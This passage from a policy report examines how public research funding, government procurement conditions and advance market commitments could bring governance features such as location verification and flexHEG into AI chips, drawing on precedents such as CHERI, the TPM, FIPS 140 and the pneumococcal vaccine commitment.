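Getting a place might be difficult. ARIA pays for integration and testing, but partners have to match this with their own money or technical work, which is hard for a firm with a handful of engineers. The Lab also exists to make AI computing cheaper, and a governance mechanism would probably make it slightly more expensive. In September ARIA (2026) described a partnership between the Lab and a £100 million procurement scheme for research that makes AI computing more efficient. Neither the Lab nor the scheme has an obvious reason to choose a device that would at best do little harm to performance.

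The Lab has one advantage over a donor who buys Nvidia servers. Its partners include young hardware companies such as Lumai, which computes with light, and Oriole Networks, which makes optical links between chips. A start-up that is still settling its design might agree to add a governance circuit. Its products would be a tiny share of the world's AI computing, so the circuit would be useful as a demonstration but would do little for enforcement.

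Another scheme, the System-on-Chip Design Accelerator, can give British researchers access to a chip-design platform, Arm's designs and tape-out. A university could plausibly use it to make a small secure processor, which doesn't need the most advanced factories. An AI accelerator that could compete with Nvidia's would be far beyond a university's means.

### ARIA, flexHEG and Scaling Trust

ARIA has a closer connection with flexHEG than any other public funder, because two of the four people who wrote the 2024 design report, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, worked there. With their co-authors, James Petrie and Onni Aarne, they argued that development would probably take several years and should therefore start before governments were sure they needed it. They pointed out that two years earlier nobody had seen a need for AI safety institutes either. They also reported an effort to build a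 first prototype from ordinary components for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. The prototype was not meant to meet all the security requirements.

The report is not ARIA policy, and ARIA does not appear to have started a programme to build flexHEG. Ammann later directed Safeguarded AI, ARIA's programme on mathematical guarantees for the behaviour of AI systems, and has since left that post.

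ARIA's Scaling Trust programme is less relevant to AI chip governance than it sounds. It will spend £49.8 million on helping AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) to negotiate with one another, keep secrets and check that others have done what they promised. The verification work mostly concerns the agents' dealings with each other and does not cover the location of exported chips.

None of the projects ARIA has funded so far appears to be about AI chip verification. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tooling projects, on subjects including cryptographic protocols, manufacturing data and watermarks hidden in a robot's movements. Two theory teams are studying whether confidentiality can be part of an AI model itself and whether models can learn to prove their answers correct. Fourteen short projects ran earlier, between December 2025 and February 2026. Judging by their titles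 in ARIA's *Scaling Trust* list, the closest to chip governance was a survey of cryptographically verifiable supply-chain data. Such data might help track GPU shipments, but that doesn't seem to have been the survey's purpose.

Chip projects can still apply. In answers to applicants' questions, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) confirms that hardware security is eligible and that ARIA is interested in tamper-resistant hardware. It also warns that "this is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage. A team with a design for a GPU enclosure would therefore do better to present it as a way for agents to prove what machine they are running on. If funded, the team would have more time and support than the 2024 flexHEG grantees. Both programmes aim for readiness level 7, but Scaling Trust has about sixteen times the budget of the flexHEG round.

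ARIA also funds speculative work outside its main programmes through "opportunity seeds", grants of up to £500,000. One of these seeds, in ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, is "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification", led by Edoardo Manino at Manchester and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham. Both specialise in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program or circuit behaves as intended. The project may therefore be about proving that a neural network works safely on a given device, which is a different problem from showing a regulator what a data centre has been doing.

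Amodo, which received the largest single flexHEG grant, is helping to build the Arena, Scaling Trust's platform for competitions between agents. Public money is therefore supporting one of the few firms with experience in chip verification, but for other work. This could keep its engineers together until a verification programme begins, or it could occupy engineers whom the field needs now.

The Arena's use of prizes may be the most useful thing to copy for chip governance. ARIA has set aside an initial £8 million, with £250,000 to be won each quarter and £1 million for the winner of each season. Some teams will only attack, trying to make other agents break their security rules. This kind of pull funding for red-teaming would suit tamper-evident enclosures well. A sponsor could send identical units to several teams and pay the first to extract the key without leaving a visible trace. Failed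 attempts would cost the sponsor only the hardware, though they would prove little if the prize were too small to attract skilled people.

### American programmes

In January 2024, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* called on the White House to order NIST to set up an interagency working group. The group would have worked to get governance mechanisms into every data-centre AI chip subject to export controls, while NIST coordinated research with industry and other public funders. President Biden left office a year later without issuing such an order.

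The Trump administration adopted a narrower version of the idea. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. It assigned the work to the Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council, in collaboration with industry. The recommendation included no research budget, and its mention of existing features suggests officials hoped to avoid much new development. Neither Nvidia's location software nor the Chip Security Act came from a public research programme.

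Several American bodies fund or do related work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has mainly tested AI models. The National Science Foundation has long funded academic research on hardware security, usually through ordinary competitive grants. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided the largest sum, $11 billion for semiconductor research. That money was for a national research centre, measurement science and advanced packaging (enclosing chips and connecting them to one another). Packaging research could help with tamper resistance, but the main programmes focused on manufacturing.

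DARPA has more experience with the kind of hardware that governance needs. In 2014 it began SHIELD, a programme to develop a security chip a tenth of a millimetre across that would cost less than a penny. A manufacturer would place the chip inside another component's package, and a buyer could query it to confirm that the component was genuine and that nobody had tampered with it. SHIELD aimed to catch counterfeit parts in military equipment, so the equipment's owner wanted the check to work. The programme did not make such chips standard in commercial electronics.

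DARPA has also paid for public attack testing. In 2020 it had more than 500 security researchers attack prototype processors from a programme called SSITH. They found ten weaknesses in about 13,000 hours of work. The researchers worked remotely through a cloud service, so the test provides little evidence about attacks by an owner who physically tampers with the chip. A test of governance hardware would have to send the device to the attackers, which is slower and more expensive because they may destroy many units.

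In March 2026 DARPA issued a classified solicitation called Bordeaux, on AI models and hardware, and suspended it in June. Outsiders can't tell whether it covered verification, protecting military AI from theft, or something else. It is therefore not clear evidence of American spending on chip governance, though secret budgets may include some.

Other governments have put their chip money mostly into securing supply. China created a state semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan in 2024 to reduce its dependence on foreign companies, and the European Union's Chips Act supports factories and pilot production lines. China, the EU and Canada do not appear to have public research programmes on AI chip governance. The government-funded European institute that is hosting Lucid Computing's test is a small exception.

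### Digital Security by Design

A completed British programme, Digital Security by Design, is a better example of what public money can do when the chip industry won't make a change on its own. It began in 2019 and promoted CHERI, a way of building memory protection into a processor. Cambridge and the American research institute SRI International had been developing CHERI since 2010, at first with DARPA funding.

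Many security flaws come from how programs written in languages such as C use memory. Such a program finds its data with a pointer, just a number giving a location. If the program has reserved 100 bytes starting at location 5,000, the last byte is at 5,099, but an ordinary processor doesn't stop a faulty instruction from reading or writing past it. An attacker who can trigger the fault may be able to read a password stored there or replace part of the program.

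CHERI replaces the plain pointer with a capability, which works as follows:

- The capability holds the location, the limits of the memory it may reach, and what the program may do there, such as read or write.
- The processor checks every use against those limits and stops an instruction that tries to go past 5,099.
- A program may narrow a capability's limits but can't widen them.
- A hidden one-bit tag marks the capability as genuine. If a program tries to forge one by writing ordinary data over it, the processor clears the tag and the capability stops working.

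Microsoft's security staff estimated in 2020 that CHERI, together with some other protections, would have blocked at least two-thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to them in 2019. But CHERI doubles the size of each pointer to 128 bits on a 64-bit machine, and developers have to recompile their software and change some programs by hand.

These costs created the market failure that the British government wanted to correct. Chip designers had little reason to add CHERI when no software used it, and software companies had little reason to adapt their programs when no chip supported it. Customers suffered from the flaws but couldn't easily tell which products had fewer. The first company to invest would have paid a lot for a feature that became useful only when others adopted it too.

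The government committed £70 million and industry was due to contribute another £117 million, or about £1.67 for each public pound. Arm used part of the funding to design Morello, a processor with CHERI built in, and began sending out development boards in January 2022. Companies and universities could then test software on physical chips, which exposed practical problems that simulation would have missed. Arm is the dominant designer of processor cores, so the equivalent for AI chips would be Nvidia agreeing to make a special GPU for researchers to take apart.

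Morello was a research prototype, and Arm didn't commit to selling it or to putting CHERI into its ordinary products. Smaller firms have gone further commercially. The European processor designer Codasip offered a CHERI design for licence in 2023. SCI Semiconductor, based in Sheffield, is putting CHERI into ICENI, a range of microcontrollers (small, cheap processors inside other equipment). Investors put £5 million into the company in September to scale up production, in a heavily oversubscribed round, according to *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (Today's Startup News, 2026). In November, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the chips as under development.

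This is modest adoption for sixteen years of research and a £187 million programme. The government evidently thinks more work is needed, because the 2026 hardware plan again promotes CHERI. lowRISC's *UKRI* announces £21 million of backing for technology to stop cyber attackers. lowRISC now lists a CHERI-based secure enclave among its products.

Regulation may increase sales of CHERI products more than the original subsidy did. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to deal with security flaws, with most duties applying from December 2027. It doesn't require CHERI, but it gives manufacturers a reason to pay for technology that reduces flaws. Because of years of public research, some manufacturers will be able to buy CHERI products when the duties begin. Advocates of governed chips likewise hope to have products available by the time rules take effect.

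A signed location check would be easier to engineer than CHERI in some respects. It doesn't affect every pointer in every program, so it can spread without years of software work. FlexHEG would be at least as disruptive as CHERI, since it changes the hardware around the chip and has to withstand physical attack. Partners would be harder to find for either. CHERI protects the customer, and Arm had no reason to fear that governments would use Morello to restrict its sales. A chipmaker might have that fear about a governance feature.

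### How far public money can take a mechanism

Public research programmes can pay for paper designs and prototypes, and the DARPA test shows that they can organise red-teaming on a scale that donors have not attempted. Morello shows that they can also reach tape-out if a chip designer takes part. But a research chip doesn't have to sell, and the chipmaker still decides whether to include the same circuit in a commercial product. A programme that ends after five years also can't maintain keys and landmark servers indefinitely.

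Government programmes are often criticised as slow, and their record is mixed. ARIA's first call for Scaling Trust closed six weeks after it opened, and the agency now reviews applications every quarter, which is fast for a public body. But the Arena, which ARIA had planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026, is now due in early 2027, according to the agency's *Scaling Trust* funding page. The British government announced its Secure Hardware Lab six months after announcing the £18 million programme. Government grants awarded in 2027 will almost certainly come too late for the first rule under the Chip Security Act, but they could fund research that provides evidence for the later studies of stronger mechanisms.

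Projects that take several years are at greater risk from changes of government. In August 2025 the Trump administration took back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit the Biden administration chose to run the national semiconductor research centre. A chip-governance project there would have lost its funder for reasons unrelated to its results. Britain's hardware plan faced a milder disruption in 2026, when responsibility for it passed from the science department to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The plan survived, and the Scaling Inference Lab got an extra £5 million.

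Secrecy has real advantages for testing, because intelligence agencies know how states attack hardware and would not share their best methods with a public laboratory. But a classified test can reassure only the government that ran it. If American officials announced that an enclosure had survived every attack their experts could mount, Chinese officials could not check the claim and might suspect the Americans of having kept a way in. This may not matter much for domestic export controls, but a treaty would also need open tests, probably with each side attacking the same design in its own laboratories.

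Foreign governments would have similar doubts about any mechanism that one state had paid for. Chinese regulators objected even to suspected tracking in the H20, so they would be unlikely to welcome a chip feature developed with Pentagon money. British funding might seem less threatening to some buyers, but Britain is a close American ally. ARIA's terms also favour projects that spend more than half their money in the UK, and they impose a small royalty when a grantee licenses its inventions to a foreign company. Nvidia could easily afford the royalty, but it is an odd charge on a safety feature that ARIA wants everybody to adopt.

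Petrie and colleagues tried to design around this distrust. They would publish the hardware and software, let chips work without any outside connection, and accept new rules only if enough of an agreed group of parties had signed them. If the group had five members and an update needed four signatures, no government could change the rules alone, but any two members could block a change. The chips might also have to install an update every three months or stop working, so members could disable them by blocking updates. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues proposed a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together, that an owner could always return to.

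With such a design, who paid for the research would matter less, since other states could inspect the result and hold some of the keys. They would still need to know that the chips leaving the factory matched the published drawings. Petrie and colleagues suggest random inspections of the supply chain, which would require cooperation from manufacturers and from the governments of the countries where they operate.

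## Security conditions on the computers that governments buy

Besides funding research, governments can refuse to buy computers that lack a feature they want. Such a condition, called a procurement requirement, needs no grant, because suppliers pay for the work and recover the cost through the price. Governments have influenced ordinary computer security this way since the 1990s. Doing the same for governed chips would be harder, because governments buy only a small share of the world's AI chips. No government appears to have required a governance feature in a public tender so far.

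### How the requirement works

A typical requirement has four steps:

1. The government puts a clause in its tender, the document that invites suppliers to bid.
2. The clause cites a technical standard, so officials don't have to define security afresh for every purchase.
3. The supplier pays an accredited laboratory to test its product against the standard.
4. If the product passes, the supplier receives a certificate, which the buyer checks before accepting the bid.

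The effect on price depends on whether the supplier makes one product for everyone. Suppose a feature costs $50 million to develop and certify, plus $20 for each chip that has it. The supplier sells 5 million chips a year, and governments buy 1% of them, or 50,000. If every chip has the feature, it adds $30 to the cost of each. If only the government's chips have it, it adds $1,020, about 4% of the price of a $25,000 chip.

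Governments would prefer the common product. The supplier may not, because putting the feature in every chip costs it $150 million, while a special version costs only $51 million. It will choose the common product if running a second product line would cost more than the $99 million difference. A firmware feature spreads easily because it adds almost nothing to the cost of each chip. A feature that private customers dislike probably won't spread, however little it costs, since the supplier can leave it out of their chips or switch it off.

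A procurement requirement pays only for what a supplier can already deliver or nearly deliver, unlike a binding promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. An agency that needs a supercomputer in 2028 can't wait for an enclosure that might be ready in 2031. If the agency requires one anyway, either nobody will bid or an official will waive the requirement. A requirement could therefore give Nvidia a reason to finish and certify a location check, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to start developing flexHEG.

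Firms can also decline to sell. Mitch and colleagues considered a scheme in which US agencies could use AI only from developers that outside assessors had approved. They concluded that it would bind only the firms that wanted federal business, and that very strict terms might drive some of those firms away.

### How much governments buy

Britain's largest planned purchase of AI computing is a £750 million supercomputer for researchers. According to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from the UK science department to organisations that might host the machine, £350 million of that is for the data centre, related infrastructure and hardware from established suppliers, and the rest is for newer kinds of chip. Even if Nvidia received the whole £350 million, roughly $465 million, that would be less than its average daily revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2026, when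 it took in more than $200 billion.

American purchases are larger. In October 2025 the Energy Department and Nvidia announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs at Argonne National Laboratory. At $25,000 each, the GPUs would cost $2.5 billion, a little over 1% of Nvidia's annual revenue. Private partners are due to provide some of the investment. Secret purchases by intelligence agencies would raise the government's share, but probably not enough to make it a leading customer.

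A small share doesn't always mean weak bargaining power. An order for 50,000 chips at $25,000 each is worth $1.25 billion, and a supplier with chips to spare would readily spend $51 million to win it. But when cloud companies would buy every chip Nvidia can make, Nvidia loses very little by selling them the government's share. A government would therefore do best to introduce a demanding clause when chips are plentiful, though officials can hardly plan when that will be.

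Governments also rent computing from cloud companies, which buy far more chips than governments do. The large cloud companies have tended to build separate facilities for sensitive government work, as Amazon did with GovCloud in 2011, and to leave their other data centres on commercial terms. This limits the influence that a clause in a government cloud contract could in principle have over a company's entire fleet.

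The US defence department has particular trouble influencing chipmakers. Its orders helped to create the semiconductor industry and once set the pace of innovation. But by 2024 leading chip firms did not seek its business and sometimes avoided it, according to *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), a National Academies report requested by Congress. The report attributes this to factors including small volumes, long development times, complex purchasing rules, strict security requirements and export restrictions. It recommends that the department become a "fast follower" that adopts commercial chips as soon as they are available, and stop expecting commercial firms to conform to its bureaucracy.

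A governance clause would go against this advice by adding another special demand. The finding matters most for mechanisms that need new silicon, because the department would be asking a chipmaker to change its design for a few orders. It matters less for a signed location report from a GPU the department would have bought anyway.

### The Trusted Platform Module

On 3 July 2007, the US defence department's chief information officer ordered that new computers bought for the department include a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), version 1.2 or later, where the technology was available. A TPM is a small security chip, usually on a computer's main circuit board. It stores cryptographic keys, records fingerprints of the software that loads when the machine starts, and can sign a report of those fingerprints for someone else to check. Caliptra does some of the same things inside a server chip.

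The order was part of a data-encryption policy the department issued a year after thieves stole a laptop and disk holding records on 26.5 million American veterans. The department didn't have to pay anyone to invent the TPM, because an industry group had already written the specification and several firms made the chips for a few dollars at most. Many business laptops already had one, and Microsoft had just released BitLocker, a disk-encryption feature that could use the TPM to protect its key.

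These conditions explain how a small buyer could get what it wanted. The world bought about 270 million PCs in 2007. If the department bought a million, it had less than 0.4% of the market, but PC makers could meet its demand with a cheap part that they already stocked and other business customers might want. The order probably helped make TPMs standard in business computers, though its separate effect is hard to measure because BitLocker encouraged the same change. Home computers mostly didn't get TPMs until Microsoft required a newer version, first in new Windows 10 machines from 2016 and then for Windows 11 in 2021.

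A computer met the purchasing rule if it contained a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, whether or not anyone used it. Makers often shipped the chip switched off, and for years many organisations never turned it on or checked its reports. A purchasing clause for governed AI chips could avoid this by tying payment to a result, such as a valid signed location report from each GPU every month, rather than to the presence of a component.

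China restricted foreign encryption hardware and promoted its own version of the TPM, so some makers left the chip out of PCs for the Chinese market or disabled it. Nvidia could likewise leave out or disable a governance feature in countries whose governments didn't want it. That would keep its foreign sales, but the chips sold there would lack a working feature to help enforce export controls.

The TPM also shows how well a cheap part can withstand tampering by its owner. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, an American hardware specialist, showed that he had extracted secrets from an Infineon TPM by probing the chip's internal wiring, which took him about six months. Someone who steals a laptop is unlikely to put in that much work, but a smuggler with thousands of GPUs might find it worthwhile.

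### FIPS 140

Federal Information Processing Standard 140 has a stronger legal basis and has lasted longer. NIST published it in January 1994 and set up a testing programme with its Canadian counterpart in 1995. The standard applies to cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages keys. US agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information must use modules that have passed the testing. A 2002 law removed agencies' power to waive this requirement.

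The version that NIST issued in 2001, FIPS 140-2, had four levels. For physical security, they worked roughly as follows:

- Level 1 required ordinary production-quality parts. Software running on a normal computer could qualify.
- Level 2 added seals or coatings that show signs of tampering.
- Level 3 required a strong enclosure, with circuits that erase the keys if someone opens its cover.
- Level 4 required the module to detect penetration from any direction and erase its keys, and to withstand or respond to extreme voltages and temperatures.

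Levels 2 to 4 cover much of what chip governance needs from an enclosure. Ansari's proposal to make tampering evident resembles Level 2, and the flexHEG enclosure that donors funded in 2024 is closer to Level 4. In 1998 IBM's 4758, a security card for servers, became the first device to pass at Level 4. A fine mesh around its circuits detected drilling, and a battery let it erase its keys even when the power was off. Banks were important customers, so private buyers helped pay for hardware built to a government standard. But a security card is small and gives off little heat, whereas an enclosure for an AI chip has to let out hundreds of watts and carry much more data.

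In an early survey of 164 modules tested against the standard, NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in 80. Suppliers had to correct the flaws before they could get a certificate. Without the purchasing rule, many suppliers would probably not have paid for the tests.

The certificate became a formality where it covered too little of the product. In January 2010 the German security firm SySS showed how to open encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim that had passed at Level 2. The encryption inside the drives was sound, but a program on the user's PC checked the password and then sent the drive an unlocking message. The message was the same every time, so an attacker could send it without knowing the password. The IBM card had a similar weakness. In 2001 Michael Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge extracted keys by exploiting the banking software that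 ran on it, without touching the enclosure.

A certificate can also discourage suppliers from fixing flaws, because it applies to a particular version of a product. A supplier that fixes a flaw may have to submit the product again, and in recent years the wait for government review has often exceeded a year. Agencies then have to choose between an old version that is certified and a safer one that is not. Some suppliers deal with the rule by offering a certified mode that customers outside government rarely use.

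A sensible certification scheme for governed chips would test the whole system, because a certificate for the GPU's key storage alone would leave out most of what a location check relies on. It would also let suppliers install urgent fixes before the laboratory has finished checking them, because the firmware will need frequent patches.

### Security terms for AI data centres on federal land

The most ambitious recent American security conditions applied to leases of government land. A lease can work like a purchase, because a company accepts conditions in return for using the land. Lease conditions may even cover more chips, since a private tenant can install far more GPUs than the government would buy for itself.

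In the White House's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), President Biden told the defence and energy departments to each look for at least three sites that companies could lease for AI data centres. The companies would pay the costs. Their leases would require them to follow security standards chosen by NIST for the buildings, equipment and model weights. Within a year, the defence department was also to issue regulations, backed by penalties, with "heightened safeguards to protect computing hardware" on its sites. The energy department would apply much the same rules on its land.

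These terms concerned theft, sabotage and intrusion. They did not mention location verification, metering or any other way for an outsider to check how a tenant used its chips. Officials could have added such a feature later, because the order required the defence department to review the hardware rules every year.

President Trump revoked the order after six months, on 23 July 2025, through the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The hardware regulations were not due for almost another six months. The new order focuses on faster permits and financial support. For military land, it says only that leases are "subject to security and force protection considerations".

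Both departments have since offered land. The Energy Department opened competitions for sites in Idaho, Tennessee, South Carolina and Kentucky between 9 September and 31 October 2025, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The Tennessee competition, at Oak Ridge, requires bidders to follow security protocols and strongly emphasizes avoiding foreign influence, according to a summary by Sweetspot, which tracks government contracts.

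In November 2026 the Army offered 25-year leases at nine bases, with proposals due by 18 January 2027. It will reject plans for a data centre without a power plant, according to Cook (2026) in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* that developers must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. The Army evidently thinks it can impose expensive conditions in exchange for land, and the ones that have attracted attention concern electricity.

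### Recent defence acts

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the defence department to write a security framework for the AI it buys and make its AI contractors follow it. The framework must address counterfeit parts, tampering, insider threats and theft. Its strictest level should give protection similar to that of national security systems, which handle classified and military information.

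According to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, the department would enforce the framework through its standard contract clauses and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, an assessment scheme for defence contractors. The act therefore already provides a clause, a standard and a way to check compliance, which an official could also use to buy governed chips.

The act doesn't specifically require them, though. Its definition of covered technology lists source code, model weights, training data, methods and evaluation software, but no chip features. The definition extends to "all associated components", and counterfeit parts are a hardware problem, so the department could probably include chip security. It would have to justify doing so, because the act requires it to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much that requirement would slow AI development.

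The table of contents of the US House of Representatives' December text of the 2027 defence bill lists a few related provisions, including a pilot of automated data-security tools for AI systems and a study of the defence department's semiconductor requirements. The department might use the study to consider whether it needs chips that can prove their location, since the military also loses equipment. The Chip Security Act would not create a purchasing condition, because it covers chips that go abroad.

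### Britain's planned supercomputer

The UK government said in its AI hardware plan that it could set "expectations for performance and security in the systems it procures". It has several chances to do so. Besides the supercomputer, it plans a multi-billion-pound programme to buy cloud infrastructure, and it expects some defence uses of AI to need hardware under close national control.

The first detailed security terms for the supercomputer are conventional. DSIT asks possible hosts to have two information security certificates, ISO 27001 and Cyber Essentials Plus, or a credible plan to obtain them by December 2028. It also wants them to meet a version of Britain's Cyber Assessment Framework adapted for supercomputers, which covers access control, monitoring, staff training and incident response. The first phase of the machine is due to open in early 2028, so a host could run it for most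 of a year before the certificates are due.

These terms are for choosing a building and an operator. The government will set conditions for much of the hardware later and could still include a governance feature in them. No tender in Britain or the United States appears to have included one so far. Classified contracts might, but they would do little to create a commercial market.

Governance features check on a chip's owner, so a government that owns a supercomputer has little need for them except as a demonstration. A British tender could ask the supplier to have each GPU answer signed location challenges for a year, let an outside body run the landmark servers, and publish the number of false alarms. Existing GPUs could probably do this. The results would help regulators decide how to treat a chip that stops replying.

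### Subsidised pilots in public services

Gomes proposes creating early customers more directly, by having development banks, aid programmes or special funds subsidise governed chips for public services in poorer countries, starting with national health systems, advice for farmers and educational platforms. Participation would be voluntary, and public audits would help build trust. Regional bodies such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations would check the chips' reports and settle disputes, giving the countries that use the chips some control over the system.

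A pilot needn't be very expensive. A thousand GPUs at $25,000 each would cost $25 million. If the governed version cost 10% more and a donor paid only the difference, the subsidy would be $2.5 million, within reach of the philanthropists who already fund chip governance. The service would still need the other $25 million, plus money for electricity and staff, and many health ministries have more urgent uses for it.

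Gomes suggests three initial rules, under which governed chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, prevent unauthorised copies of the most capable models, and check in with an overseer at regular intervals. A hospital system that runs a small medical model would test the third rule well but would seldom trigger the first two. The pilot could therefore show whether governed chips are workable for ordinary operators, but it would provide much less evidence about whether they can detect a developer hiding a large training run.

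Gomes expects adoption to be politically easiest in public services, but choosing them also carries a political risk. A chip that missed its check-in would lose some of its capabilities, and if a broken internet connection caused this in a hospital, the political damage would be considerable. Gomes cites a warning that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries from using governed chips. A first pilot would be safer if a missed check-in only raised an alert, at least until the operators knew how often the system failed.

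Subsidies can't make up for the lack of a product. A pilot of location checks and signed firmware reports could start soon on existing GPUs, but a pilot of tamper-resistant enclosures would have to wait for a supplier, and one of flexHEG for a chip.

### Slower or dearer chips

An official might reasonably object that a governance clause would leave the government with worse computers than private buyers have. The National Academies report gives this objection some support, warning that the defence department's concerns about supply-chain security have been pushing it towards chips years behind the best available. Those concerns were mostly about who made the chips and where, but requiring a special feature could have the same effect if only an older model offered it.

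If a mechanism slowed the chips by 5%, the government would need about 5.3% more of them to do the same work. That would add at most about £18 million to the £350 million part of the British supercomputer, and less in practice because some of the money will go on the building. That is a lot to pay for a demonstration and about as much as Britain's entire hardware security programme. A delay could be worse, since a chip that arrives a year late may already have a faster successor.

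A location check that runs occasionally in firmware should cause almost no loss of performance, but FlexHEG's effect on performance is still unknown. The British supercomputer will consist of several modules with different kinds of hardware, so the government could put a governance feature in just one. Researchers with urgent work could use the ordinary modules while engineers compared them with the modified one.

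## Advance commitments to buy governed chips

A tender condition works only for a product that suppliers have nearly finished. For a product that doesn't exist yet, a buyer can make an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a stated amount if the product meets a stated specification. This is a form of pull funding, so the buyer keeps the money if nobody delivers. No government or donor appears to have made such a commitment for governed chips. Britain has made one for AI chips and awarded £146.8 million under it in December 2026, but the condition it announced was high performance.

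### What the buyer has to settle

A chipmaker will want five things in writing before it spends anything:

1. Specification. The buyer describes what the product must do and leaves the design to the supplier. For a location check, the condition might be that 99.9% of chips answer a signed challenge every day for a month.
2. Price. The buyer either pays for the whole chip or adds a top-up to what ordinary customers pay. With a top-up, a donor can encourage sales of a $30,000 chip without buying any.
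3. Quantity. The buyer names a number of chips, or a fund that pays out until it is empty.
4. Judge. Somebody independent decides whether the product passes, because the buyer saves money by failing it and the seller earns money if it passes.
5. Legal force. The buyer signs a contract that a court would enforce, or puts the money in trust.

Legal force matters because of what economists call the hold-up problem. Once a company has spent $100 million on a design, it can't recover the money. The buyer can then offer barely more than the cost of manufacture, and the company will do better to accept than to sell nothing. A company that expects this won't start the design. A binding commitment prevents this by fixing the price before the company spends the money.

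Once a chipmaker has developed the feature, a government can also make it compulsory and pay nothing for it, which a vaccine buyer can't do. A contract for governed chips would therefore need to keep the payment due even if a mandate came first. Otherwise a company that got the mechanism working would make a mandate easier to impose and could lose its payment as a result.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

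The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster made the case for advance purchase commitments in *Strong Medicine* (2004). Drug companies did little research on malaria and other diseases of poor countries because the people who needed the vaccines couldn't pay much for them. Kremer and Glennerster wanted donors to promise in advance a price that would make the research worthwhile for the companies. In 2005, a working group that Kremer co-chaired suggested committing $3 billion to a malaria vaccine, or $15 for each of the first 200 million courses.

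Donors started with an easier target, a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, and the scheme began in 2009. To qualify, a vaccine had to protect against the strains behind at least 60% of serious infections in its target region, including three named strains. A company received up to $7 a dose at first, of which the donors' fund paid $3.50. In return, the company had to keep supplying poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose.

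Each company's share of the fund depended on how much it promised to make. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which was 15% of the target of 200 million, so each could earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, that money would run out after about 64 million doses, and each company would then owe roughly 236 million more at the lower price.

*Advance Market Commitments* (2020), by Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, reports that companies had developed three vaccines, more than 150 million children had received them, and an estimated 700,000 lives had been saved. It is hard to know how much of this the commitment caused. Rotavirus vaccines, which had no such commitment, spread more slowly in poor countries, which suggests that the commitment helped, but this comparison is far from an experiment. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières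 argued that the donors had overpaid two large companies for vaccines the companies were already developing for rich countries.

Both vaccines were in late trials when the donors made their pledges, so the scheme probably did more to get factories built than to get vaccines invented. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020), by the same three economists, finds that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to completion. When it is close, the main problem is production capacity. A top-up on each dose isn't enough, because a company can collect the same money slowly from a small factory, so the buyer should also tie payment to promised supply. When the product is distant, the commitment has to reward research, and the prize must be large enough to cover the risk that the research fails.

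Location verification resembles the pneumococcal vaccine. A prototype exists, and a buyer could reasonably ask for a set number of chips by a set date. FlexHEG is more like what a malaria vaccine was in 2004. A buyer would be guessing at the cost, the delivery date and whether anyone could make it, and would have to offer a large sum to attract a serious attempt.

### How large a premium

Suppose a buyer offers a chipmaker a premium on each governed chip. The chipmaker should accept if

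π·N·(m − c) ≥ F,

where F is the cost of redesigning the chip, N the number of chips in the commitment, m the premium per chip, c the extra cost of making each governed chip, and π the chance of being paid. The chance of payment covers both technical failure and a buyer who backs out. Rearranging gives the smallest premium that works:

m = c + F/(π·N).

In a purely illustrative case, the redesign costs $100 million, the commitment covers 50,000 chips, each chip costs an extra $100 to make, and the chipmaker sees an 80% chance of being paid. To break even on average, the chipmaker needs a premium of $100 plus $100 million divided by 40,000 (80% of 50,000), or $2,600 per chip. That is about 9% of the price of a $30,000 chip.

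If the commitment covers only 5,000 chips, the premium rises to $25,100. The table shows this change and three others, each made to the original figures.

| Case | Premium per chip | Share of a $30,000 price | Total premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $2,600 | 9% | $130 million |
| 5,000 chips instead of 50,000 | $25,100 | 84% | $126 million |
| Payment certain | $2,100 | 7% | $105 million |
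| 40% chance of payment | $5,100 | 17% | $255 million |
| Preparing also makes a mandate likelier | $4,600 | 15% | $230 million |

Cutting the order from 50,000 chips to 5,000 barely changes the total premium, because most of it pays for the redesign. The buyer would then pay $55,100 for each $30,000 chip, which an official would struggle to defend to an auditor. The premium on 50,000 chips would be easy to defend, but the full order would cost $1.63 billion. A $130 million top-up fund could avoid both problems by paying only the premium on 50,000 chips that cloud companies were going to buy anyway, as long as those companies accepted the governed version.

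Private customers might want a discount on governed chips. If they want $1,000 off each chip, the premium has to rise from $2,600 to $3,600, and the fund to $180 million. If they dislike the feature enough to want a larger discount, it could easily become the largest part of the total cost.

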